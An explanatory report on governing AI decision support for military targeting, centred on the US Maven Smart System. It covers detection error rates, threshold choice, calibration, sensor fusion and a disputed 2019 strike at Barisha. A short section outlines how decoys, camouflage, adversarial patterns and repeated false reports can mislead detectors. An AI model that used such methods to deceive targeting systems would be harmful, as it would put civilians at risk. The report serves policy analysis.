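# Governing AI Systems That Shape What Commanders See

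## What these systems do and why they raise a separate question of governance

A decision support system is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations, which a person then accepts or rejects. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Air-defence crews use it to detect objects in the sky, and a planner can use it to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, distinguishes these older tools from the ones now in dispute. The older tools follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance, and the same input always gives the same output. The newer ones rely on machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from many examples and applies them to new material. This lets the program process things for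 which nobody could write rules, such as months of drone video, but it also means that people often cannot establish how the program reached a given output.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists what the software can do: filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and propose actions, including targets to attack. One system may do any or all of these. Armies also use decision support for supply, maintenance and wargames, but most of the debate concerns targeting, where a mistake can kill people who had no part in the fighting.

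A headquarters works from a common operational picture, the shared display of friendly forces, adversaries and civilians. Once a paper map and now usually a screen, it has always been incomplete. Staff use it to run the targeting cycle, the repeating sequence in which a force chooses what to attack, attacks it and checks the result. National doctrines divide the cycle differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several into four phases: commanders set the goals; staff identify targets, list them and match each to a weapon; a unit finds the target and attacks it; and analysts assess the effect. In practice the phases overlap, and a force may go back a step when new information arrives.

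Positive identification happens within that cycle. It is the judgement that the thing in view is what the attacker believes it to be and is a lawful target. In US usage, the standard for this judgement is reasonable certainty. Once a truck has been detected, someone still has to establish that it carries rockets and not flour, and that it is the same truck an informant described an hour earlier.

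### One object, from sensor to strike

Suppose the truck is parked under trees beside a warehouse, and a drone films it. At this point the truck is a patch of pixels in a vast amount of footage. Someone has already made one selection by sending the drone here rather than to the next valley.

A computer-vision model, a program trained on labelled images to recognise kinds of object, scans the footage and marks the patch as a vehicle. The result, called a detection, consists of a box on the image, a label, and usually a confidence score, which is the number the model assigns to its label. Other software then combines the detection with reports from elsewhere, a step engineers call sensor fusion. A radar satellite may have recorded something metallic at the same spot, and an intercepted phone call may mention a delivery. If the software matches these reports to one another, the common operational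 picture shows one symbol in place of several uncertain reports.

The next product is a recommendation. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a hypothetical example. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It returns a list with a confidence level, sources, and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each target. Putting an object on this list is called target nomination, and it happens before anyone approves a strike. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The new option involves a bomb with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must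 then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to bystanders.

People do make that last decision. But by the time the commander sees the truck, earlier steps have determined where to look, what counts as a vehicle, which reports belong together and which of many candidates deserves attention first. The commander can reject this truck but never gets to consider a second one that the model missed, and a family sheltering in the warehouse is included in the estimate of civilian harm only if some sensor or database recorded them.

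### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is American. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with software to label objects in drone imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the project to a shortage of analysts. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the video, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against the company's part in military AI. Palantir, which sells software for integrating and analysing data, joined soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner ever since.

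"Maven" is the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform people work on, built on Palantir's software. It puts those models' detections and other data on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video with yellow boxes, and users check the labels. A user can then select a marked object, compare the aircraft that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to target, order the strike, and watch the effect through the same feeds. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, also lists a tool for deciding which intelligence may go to allies, and functions that use large language models. Much of this account rests on company papers and staged demonstrations, so it is better evidence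 of how the system is meant to work than of how it performs under pressure.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. According to CSIS, it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By January 2026 it had about 50,000. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number above 100,000 in September and tied the latest jump to the war with Iran. The total does not show how many people judge targets. The platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data.

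The Pentagon calls a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget a "programme of record". Palantir has said that Project Maven gained that status in 2023 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Separately, on 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered that the Smart System become a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. In the same letter, he moved oversight from the imagery agency to the Pentagon's AI office and gave the Army charge of future contracts with Palantir, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. On 22 September Harper still described the change as an instruction to be carried out, and there has since been no public confirmation that it took effect on time.

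The system's formal status may matter less than its funding and the military's dependence on it. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion in May 2025, and its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a companion platform for managing strikes. Every US regional command was using the system by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Once an institution has retired its older tools and trained its staff on a new one, it will find it hard to go back.

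### What the systems offer

The most obvious benefit of these systems is that they can examine imagery that people don't have time to look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. The Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. Without software, nobody would examine most of that material, so it could not be used to protect anyone, including civilians. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before these tools his people spent about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. If the software reverses those proportions, people will have more time for judgement.

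These systems also save time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that staff used to carry detections by hand across eight or nine systems, and that work which once took hours now takes a few steps on one screen. The time saved matters a good deal when the target is a missile launcher that fires and drives away. CSIS credits the platform with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

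The claim that these systems reduce mistakes is plausible but less well supported. A shared picture should make it less likely that one office will plan a strike beside a hospital that another office knows about. Some commentators whom Blanchard and Bruun cite expect better estimates of civilian harm, for instance because software can map the infrastructure around a target. CSIS claims that the Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but its evidence covers only time saved and staff numbers. It gives no error rates from before and after the system's introduction, which it would need to support the claim about quality. Blanchard and Bruun also observe that a faster process allows more attacks in quick succession, some of them before better information about the target has come in.

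### How they differ from autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats and scholars have argued about such weapons for years. Nadibaidze and colleagues think this attention is lopsided, because other military uses of AI may have more influence on who gets attacked.

Blanchard and Bruun identify two differences between autonomous weapons and decision support systems. The first is that autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase of the targeting cycle, while decision support can enter at almost any phase, including the early one in which staff draw up target lists. The second is how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the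 output and acts on it. Protection against the weapon's errors therefore depends on limiting the types of target it may attack and the area and duration of its use, and on having some means of calling it off, while protection against a decision support system's errors depends on whether the person using it can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

So a person decides, but on evidence that a machine has selected, which also changes the legal question. The user of an autonomous weapon judges whether an attack is lawful before switching the weapon on, and the worry is that circumstances will change afterwards. With decision support, the software supplies the evidence the user relies on to judge whether an attack is lawful.

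The boundary between support systems and autonomous weapons is not firm. The American Patriot air-defence missile can fall on either side, depending on a setting. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, while in automatic mode the system engages by itself. A similar shift can happen without a change of setting. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves a rapid stream of recommendations has in effect turned a support system into an autonomous weapon.

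### Whether they need rules of their own

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems need separate rules. Policy on lethal autonomy relies on a human decision as the safeguard, and has largely left decision support alone because a human still decides. They think this reasoning fails because these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The software frames the options and produces so many, so quickly, that people short of time can hardly verify them independently. People still give formal approval, but with less scrutiny. They add that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover these systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues have a related reservation about the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens human judgement when in some settings it seems to weaken it. Part of this case is still conjecture,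 because the technical failures that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list come from experiments with AI models, and they claim that such failures could plausibly occur in military systems.

The opposing view is that these tools inform commanders, and that the law already governs what commanders must do with the information. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The laws of war bind the people who plan and order attacks, wherever their information comes from, and Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that those laws allow people to rely on automated tools, within limits. Commanders have always depended on scouts, analysts and staff officers who chose what to report, and doctrine has long required others to vet a target before anyone approves it. It would also be hard to define which tools a special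 regime should cover. The Smart System handles budgets as well as strikes, and a definition wide enough to include every tool that shapes a targeting decision might include a spreadsheet. Stricter rules could even do harm if they pushed staff back to slower methods that leave most of the imagery unwatched.

Much of the argument here depends on comparing these systems with a human staff, and the comparison is only partly sound. A commander can ask an analyst why she thinks the truck is military and hear the doubt in her answer, but many models output a number instead of a reason. A fault in a model can also recur in every headquarters that uses it, while an analyst's bad habit affects only the cases on her desk. These differences do not prove that new law is necessary, since better training, testing and procurement under existing law might deal with them. Blanchard and Bruun themselves treat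 having no special international approach as one of three defensible options. The other two are widening the talks on autonomous weapons and opening a separate process.

The two sides agree that commanders must verify their targets, but disagree about whether a commander working from one of these screens can. The strike on a school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026 has sharpened that dispute, whatever part software played in it. Whether verification is possible depends on how often the software is wrong, how visible its errors are to the person approving the strike, and how much time and independent information that person has. Existing duties can work if a reviewer can usually catch a false label, but otherwise the commander is legally required to verify targets and has no practical way to do so.

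## How software detects objects in sensor data, and how it gets them wrong

A detector learns from thousands of images in which human annotators have drawn a box around each object of interest and given it a label such as "truck" or "missile launcher". A single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a history of Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The model starts as a large set of arbitrary numbers. It processes an image and outputs boxes and labels, and a training program measures how far these differ from the annotators' and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. The program repeats this many thousands of times. The model keeps whatever patterns of shape, shadow and background helped it match the annotators, because nobody gives it a definition of a launcher. If every launcher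 in the training images stood on sand, sand may be one of those patterns.

After training, the model can process new images, such as the drone's footage of the truck parked under trees. Software cuts each frame into pieces small enough for the model, which converts the pixel values into measurements of edges, textures and larger shapes. The model then proposes boxes at many positions in the frame, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every type of object on its list. It can only assign types on that list, so it will treat a farm machine missing from the list either as background or as the most similar type on it. Several boxes usually cover the same truck, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

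In the last step, the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the operator's screen shows a box that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49. A place where the software has discarded a box looks the same to the operator as empty ground.

With video, the software repeats this process for every frame. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's early boxes flickered because the model would find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Analysts found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the software. It also took some work to decide how to mark objects on the display, because a solid blob over a person, unlike an open box, might cover the weapon on his shoulder.

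### Precision, recall and the base rate

A detector can flag something that is not a launcher, or miss something that is. Engineers measure these errors separately:

- Precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- Recall = correct detections ÷ all the real objects of that kind in the data

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. That gives 45 correct alarms (90 per cent of 50) and 199 false ones (2 per cent of 9,950). Recall, the share of launchers found, is 90 per cent, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 45 ÷ 244, or about 18 per cent.

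The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other vehicles that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is only 0.005, so ordinary vehicles far outnumber launchers, and even a small error rate on ordinary vehicles produces more false alarms than correct ones. If the same detector examined 10,000 vehicles at missile bases and 2,000 of them were launchers, it would give 1,800 correct alarms and 160 false ones, a precision of 92 per cent. Precision measured in a test is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment unless launchers are about as common in both.

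"Accuracy", the word officials and journalists use most, can hide all this. The detector in the example is 98 per cent accurate because it sorts 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5 per cent accurate.

### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but also some real launchers that scored low. The middle row below shows the detector just described, and the other two rows, whose figures are also invented, show how the same model might perform at other thresholds.

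| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | 796 | 6% |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |

If an analyst needs two minutes to check an alarm, the low setting creates about 28 hours of work, the middle one about eight hours and the high one under two. A headquarters that can't spare 28 hours may be safer with a higher setting, since a hurried check of 845 alarms could let through more mistakes than a careful check of 50. But at the high setting the software will miss 20 launchers, which can still fire.

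The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a score *p* is a true probability, a detection is worth showing when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *M* is the harm from a miss and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. The threshold is therefore *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). Where a false alarm wastes only an analyst's time and a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold should be 5 per cent. Where a strike follows with little further checking, a false alarm may lead to the deaths of everyone in the truck, and the formula gives a threshold close to 100 per cent. A system should therefore require a higher score to put the truck on a target list than to flag it for a second look.

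Engineers cannot determine from data how serious each kind of error is. The supplier can measure what the model finds and misses at each threshold, but the officers who answer for the operation should choose the threshold, with legal advice, because that choice affects who bears the risk. There is a reasonable case for letting the unit in the field adjust the setting. A unit under rocket fire, for example, has good reason to want every possible launcher on its screen. The unit knows what it is facing, but it is less likely to know the model's tested error rates. A higher headquarters could set a permitted range and let the unit adjust the threshold within it, provided that the unit records each change. CSIS describes the yellow boxes in the Maven Smart System and the people who check the labels, but it does not say what score an object needs to get a box or who sets that score.

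American planners seem to expect tolerance for error to vary by place. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson reports an argument officials made to her about a war in the western Pacific. They argued that once commercial ships have had time to leave an area of sea, everything still there is in effect the enemy's, so an algorithm that detects a ship without identifying it is good enough. This assumes that the base rate of enemy ships is high and that a false alarm does little harm. Both assumptions fail if a fishing crew never got a warning to leave, and the detector's output would not show that they had failed.

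### Confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions

The formula for the threshold works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Of all the detections with a score of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. In symbols, for every score *s*,

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. It pushes the scores for the right labels on the training images towards 1, and the model can end up giving high scores on new images as well, whether or not it has them right. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with the true answers on a separate set of images and rescaling them. The correction holds for material that resembles those images.

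In war, the data a model receives seldom matches the data it was trained on. Engineers call this difference a distribution shift. Changes in terrain, weather or season can cause one, since bare trees, snow on a roof and long winter shadows all change the pixels. A new sensor can also cause one even if the scene is unchanged, because a thermal camera records heat while an ordinary camera records reflected light.

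A US Air Force experiment, which Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021, is the clearest public example of confidence scores failing along with the detections. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the experimental program first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An operator who trusted the scores would have expected one mistake in ten detections and got seven or eight. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which change made the program less accurate. Simpson's account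 also lacks a definition of "right". Still, a gap this large makes it hard to justify a strike on the basis of a raw score.

Maven's models had the same trouble in the field. *Point, click, destroy* gives success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson told Hendrix that on small unmanned boats, spray on the lens could make an algorithm lose the ship it was tracking.

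Retraining can fix much of this. According to Bateman and Manson, the models were not suited to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American staff gathered more satellite imagery, had companies retrain the models overnight on the columns of tanks heading for Kyiv, and began to find targets. But retraining requires labelled examples from the new place, and an army often gets those only once the fighting has begun. There are few images of some objects, such as Chinese missiles, because developers can't film them freely the way driverless-car developers film pedestrians. Researchers fill the gap with artificial images, which help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

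### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns

An enemy can also cause these failures on purpose. An inflatable or plywood launcher has the right outline from above and produces a false alarm, which may draw a strike onto whatever stands next to it. Nets, branches or a barn roof lower a real launcher's score below the threshold, so the detector misses it. Armies used both methods against human observers long before computer vision, but detectors make them more attractive in one respect, because a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy.

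Adversarial patterns are markings designed to make a model mislabel or miss an object. Someone with a copy of the model, or of a similar one, can calculate which changes to an image would affect the model's score most, then paint or print them on the object. A person may see only an odd patch of colour, while the model labels a tank as a car or draws no box around it. But a pattern computed for one model may fail on another, and distance, angle and mud all weaken it.

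Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns of the opposite result, in which inputs of this kind lead a system to label civilian infrastructure as a military objective. This is technically possible, but she argues from the general properties of AI models rather than from tests on fielded military systems, so how often such an attack would succeed in war remains unknown. Ordinary decoys are cheaper, need no access to the model, and are probably the more pressing problem. A second kind of sensor can expose many of them, for instance by showing that an apparent launcher has no engine heat.

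### What the public record says about performance

The best-known comparison with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, and human analysts 84 per cent of the time. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Military Times repeats these figures in the present tense in an article written after the Minab strike, but they describe models that are now at least two years old. They also merge misses and false alarms into one percentage, and compare people working alone with software working alone, although in practice people check the software's output. The analysts' 84 per cent applies only to images they looked at, so it doesn't count the objects they miss in footage that nobody has time to watch.

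Older figures conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm, which the team sent to the Middle East in December 2017, reached about 80 per cent within a week of combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that detections were wrong more than half the time in Somalia, where the team deployed algorithms at about the same time. Both could be true, because the places differed and the 80 per cent has no stated definition. But the more flattering figure came out while the project was winning support, and the Somalia figure took years to emerge.

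*Point, click, destroy* adds that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area of 20 by 20 kilometres would produce 4,000 errors. The review doesn't give the date of the measurement or the number of correct detections, which is needed to calculate precision.

Detection software has also had real successes. During a live American raid in Somalia, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just as US forces were about to launch a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than one second. Detecting bystanders that quickly could save lives, which is the strongest argument for these systems. But the account doesn't include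 how many rocks and bushes the software marked as people in the same footage, and an operator who has seen many false detections may disregard a correct one.

Since 2024 officials have published very little about error compared with what they have published about speed. In Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), says that Maven had substantially shortened targeting work in exercises. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since a 2023–24 assessment, but gives no detection rates. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists matching or exceeding human performance in detection as a goal, which suggests that the agency had not fully achieved it. Manson told Bateman that target recognition on board small drones had not been successful, although in a summer 2025 demonstration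 for the chairman of the joint chiefs the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

The agency now formally evaluates models against set criteria, which include a standard model card. By 2025 it had accredited two, one from its own Maven programme and one from a partner in the intelligence community, according to MeriTalk. Model cards usually record what a model is for, what data it learned from and how it scored in tests, so the agency presumably has accuracy figures that outsiders lack. It also labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) to show that no human took part in making them, as Breaking Defense reported. Readers can take the label as a warning, but it doesn't show how often such products are wrong. No accuracy figure for the models in use in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap with human analysts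 has closed. AI vision in general has improved a great deal since 2024, and Maven's models very likely have too. For a commander, the size of that improvement and the weather in which it holds matter more than the trend.

### Barisha: a vehicle is not yet a target

Better detection would still leave open whether a detected object is hostile. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, at Barisha in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, three men were in a van on the road through the village. American helicopters fired on the van, killing the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm.

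Most American surveillance was watching the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a parallel version of the investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, names Manson's book as the first public disclosure of Maven's part in the raid. The claim about the software therefore rests on Manson's reporting, while the dispute about the victims is much older.

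The military has maintained that the van was a threat. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said within days that it had "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed", as NPR recalls. An unnamed defence official told NPR (2019) that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on the helicopters. Barakat said that it carried no weapons and that his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. Relatives said the dead men ran a van service and belonged to no armed group. The account that the military shared with NPR (2020) contained no evidence that they were combatants or meant to threaten the troops. NPR (2023) later obtained confidential documents that, in its view, exposed flaws in the Pentagon's claim to have hit no civilians. The Defense Department rejected the allegation as "not credible", partly because the photographs that NPR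 and Airwars supplied lacked metadata. Just Security describes this requirement as apparently new. The Pentagon later acknowledged to NPR (2024) that it had opened a formal investigation, but it never released the results, according to Shabibi.

If the reporting about Maven is right, the software found a vehicle, as its makers built it to do. In a test, this would count as a correct detection and raise both precision and recall. A high confidence score would have meant only that the object was very probably a vehicle. Hostility depends on what the people inside are doing and intend, and a van full of fighters can look exactly like a van full of farm workers. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that "distinction is difficult". He described positive identification as telling a decision-maker how confident an analyst is that a target is a combatant and not a civilian, and a detector's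 score for "vehicle" does not supply that confidence.

The detection may still have mattered because, according to Shabibi, the people watching had overlooked the van. Without the software, the commander might never have had to judge it. Detecting the van helps troops on the ground if it is attacking them, but it also meant that the commander had to decide within a short time, at night and with most cameras pointing elsewhere, whether the men inside were a threat. The record of what the van did before the helicopters fired could show whether he decided well. The official who wrote to NPR in 2019 said that the military would review its surveillance footage.

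## How separate sources are merged into one picture

A detection from one camera is weak grounds for a strike, so a headquarters compares it with radar, intercepted calls, informants' reports and older records. According to CSIS, staff used to do most of this by hand, partly because many sensors used incompatible data formats. Software now does much of it through sensor fusion. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, count faster integration of intelligence sources among the main benefits of AI for commanders. Sources with different weaknesses can also correct one another. Radar works through cloud that blocks a camera's view, and a camera can show that a metallic object on the radar is a bus shelter.

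### From reports to a track

Before the software can combine the reports, it has to convert them all to one frame of reference. The drone's video locates the truck by pixels in a frame, the radar satellite by distance and angle, and the informant by the name of a road. Graf (2026) points out in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that metres, pixels and angles are not directly comparable. The conversion adds errors. If the software has the camera's direction wrong by one degree, a truck five kilometres away will appear almost 90 metres from its true position. Clock errors matter too, because a truck driving at 60 km/h covers a kilometre in a minute.

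Next the software works out which reports concern the same object. A common method is to compare the distance between two reported positions with the error expected in each:

*d*² = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² ÷ (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the reported positions along one line, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their typical errors. If the reports lie 150 metres apart and have typical errors of 100 and 50 metres, *d* is about 1.3, so they could easily describe one truck, and on an empty road they probably do. In a market town, a dozen trucks might fit equally well, and a wrong match can attach an informant's report of rockets to a baker's van. If two reports of the same truck are not matched, it appears as two trucks, which may look like the start of a convoy.

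Once the software has matched the reports, it updates its estimate. The standard method is a weighted average in which each report counts in proportion to 1 ÷ *σ*². The report with the 50-metre error therefore counts four times as much as the other, and the merged position has a typical error of about 45 metres, better than either report alone. This improvement depends on the two errors being independent.

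Finally, the common operational picture displays a track, which is a symbol with a position, type, direction and history. Between sightings, the software can move the symbol along the truck's last known course. A symbol moving down a road may therefore represent a truck that no sensor has recorded for ten minutes.

### How one report can count twice

Fusion also combines evidence about what an object is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

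odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of receiving it if the site is military, divided by the probability of receiving it if the site is civilian. Suppose a site has a 1 per cent chance of being military, or odds of 1 to 99, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. One report multiplies the odds by 10, raising them to 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. A second, independent report raises them to 100 to 99, or about 50 per cent.

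Now suppose that the second report merely repeats the first. Someone would have repeated it whether or not the site was military, so the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the right answer is still 9 per cent. Software that treats the copy as new evidence will give 50 per cent, and more copies make the error worse:

| Reports received | Chance if all are independent | Chance if all repeat the first |
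|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 99% | 9% |

Most real cases fall between the two columns. The correct calculation multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects only what the second report adds to the first. If that factor is 2, the chance rises to about 17 per cent.

Copies can arise without anyone being careless. An analyst records an intercepted call in a database, an ally reads the entry and writes its own assessment, and a month later the software retrieves both. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists other causes, including streams of data that reuse the same map or the same earlier estimate. Two drones running the same detection model also don't provide independent evidence, because if the model mistakes a hay baler for a launcher on one drone, it will probably do so on the other. An enemy can exploit this duplication. Trabucco and Larsen name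 data poisoning, the planting of false data, as a risk of these systems, and one agent sending the same lie through four channels could produce the bottom row of the table.

### Merging sources that may not be independent

Double counting is easiest to avoid when every sensor sends its raw measurements to one computer, which can count each measurement once. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, note that these centralised networks generally give better estimates but need a great deal of communication and are prone to failure. In a distributed network, each station merges what it has and passes the result to its neighbours. This network is harder to disable, but a station can receive its own information back from a neighbour and treat it as confirmation.

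Covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann devised, guards against this. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

1 ÷ *σ*² = *w* ÷ *σ*₁² + (1 − *w*) ÷ *σ*₂²

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that minimizes the merged error. Ordinary fusion adds the two terms without weights. With the weights, merging an estimate with a copy of itself gives back the original error, as it should. For positions on a map, matrices called covariances replace *σ*² and record the error in each direction. A second source can then still improve the estimate. If one sensor is accurate east to west and another north to south, the merged estimate will be fairly accurate in both directions.

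*State Estimation* (2026) describes the results of covariance intersection as pessimistic, because the method treats all the sources as fully correlated and cannot use whatever independent information they contain. Split covariance intersection uses some of that information by separating the part of each error that the sources may share from the part that is known to be independent. Suppose that two drones each locate a launcher with a typical error of 100 metres, made up of 80 metres from a map they both use and 60 metres from their own cameras. (Such errors combine by their squares, so 80² + 60² = 100².) Ordinary fusion would give an error of 71 metres and covariance intersection 100 metres. The split method gives 91 metres, which is correct if the map causes the same error for both drones. Cros and colleagues extend the method to cases in which the shared error is known, and prove that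 their version gives the tightest safe bound for two estimates.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends two further measures. Stations can share only the new information in their latest measurements, not their full conclusions, so that less is counted twice. Engineers can also compare the system's actual errors with its estimated errors. In the drone example, ordinary fusion would produce squared errors about 1.6 times as large as estimated, and a persistent gap like that would be a sign that the engineers had overlooked some dependence. An army could run this check in exercises, using its own vehicles, whose positions it knows.

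None of this corrects bad inputs. Covariance intersection assumes that each source's stated error is correct and that the reports concern the same object. A cautious rule also cannot settle whether a site is military. A similar rule for odds, which averages the two reports instead of multiplying them, would give 9 per cent in the example above. That figure is right if the second report is a copy of the first, but much too low if it is independent, in which case a real launcher might go unexamined. Someone therefore has to know where the reports came from. CSIS's accounts of the Maven Smart System and its Ukrainian counterpart, Delta, describe many sources on one map but not the rule either system uses to combine them.

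### How old records mislead

Databases add another kind of error, because a record that was correct when it was entered can become out of date. Suppose that 2 per cent of sites change use each year and nobody updates their records. After ten years, about 18 per cent of the labels would be wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰, ignoring the few sites that change and then change back), and after twenty years about 33 per cent would be. On a list of 1,000 military sites, all correctly identified ten years ago, roughly 180 would now be something else, such as housing, a clinic or an empty lot.

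A record should therefore count for less as it ages. Under the same assumption, if an analyst was certain of a label when writing it, the odds that it is still correct ten years later are only about 4.5 to 1. How quickly a record should lose weight depends on the object and on events. An airfield may keep its use for fifty years, while a truck may leave in five minutes. Near a front line, a school can become a barracks within a week, or a barracks can become a shelter.

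Fusion can conceal the age of a record. If a system stamps each entry with the date it was copied, a ten-year-old label imported yesterday looks one day old. If three databases copied the label from the same survey, their entries will match, and the software may count the match as evidence that the label is correct. A correction to one database may also never reach the others, a problem that comes up again in the Minab strike.

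### What a single symbol leaves out

Systems merge reports because a busy commander wants to see one red square instead of nine conflicting messages. But very different evidence can produce the same red square. A drone may be filming the object now, or the square may be based on last week's satellite pass and a guess about where the object went.

Averaging can also erase disagreement. If two informants place a command post in villages four kilometres apart, averaging their reports may put the symbol in the field between, where neither thinks it is. Combining odds can have the same effect. Suppose a site starts with a 1 per cent chance of being military. If one report multiplies the odds by 10 and another divides them by 10, the chance returns to 1 per cent. The disputed site then looks the same on the screen as an unexamined one, although the obvious next step for the disputed site is to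 find out which report is wrong.

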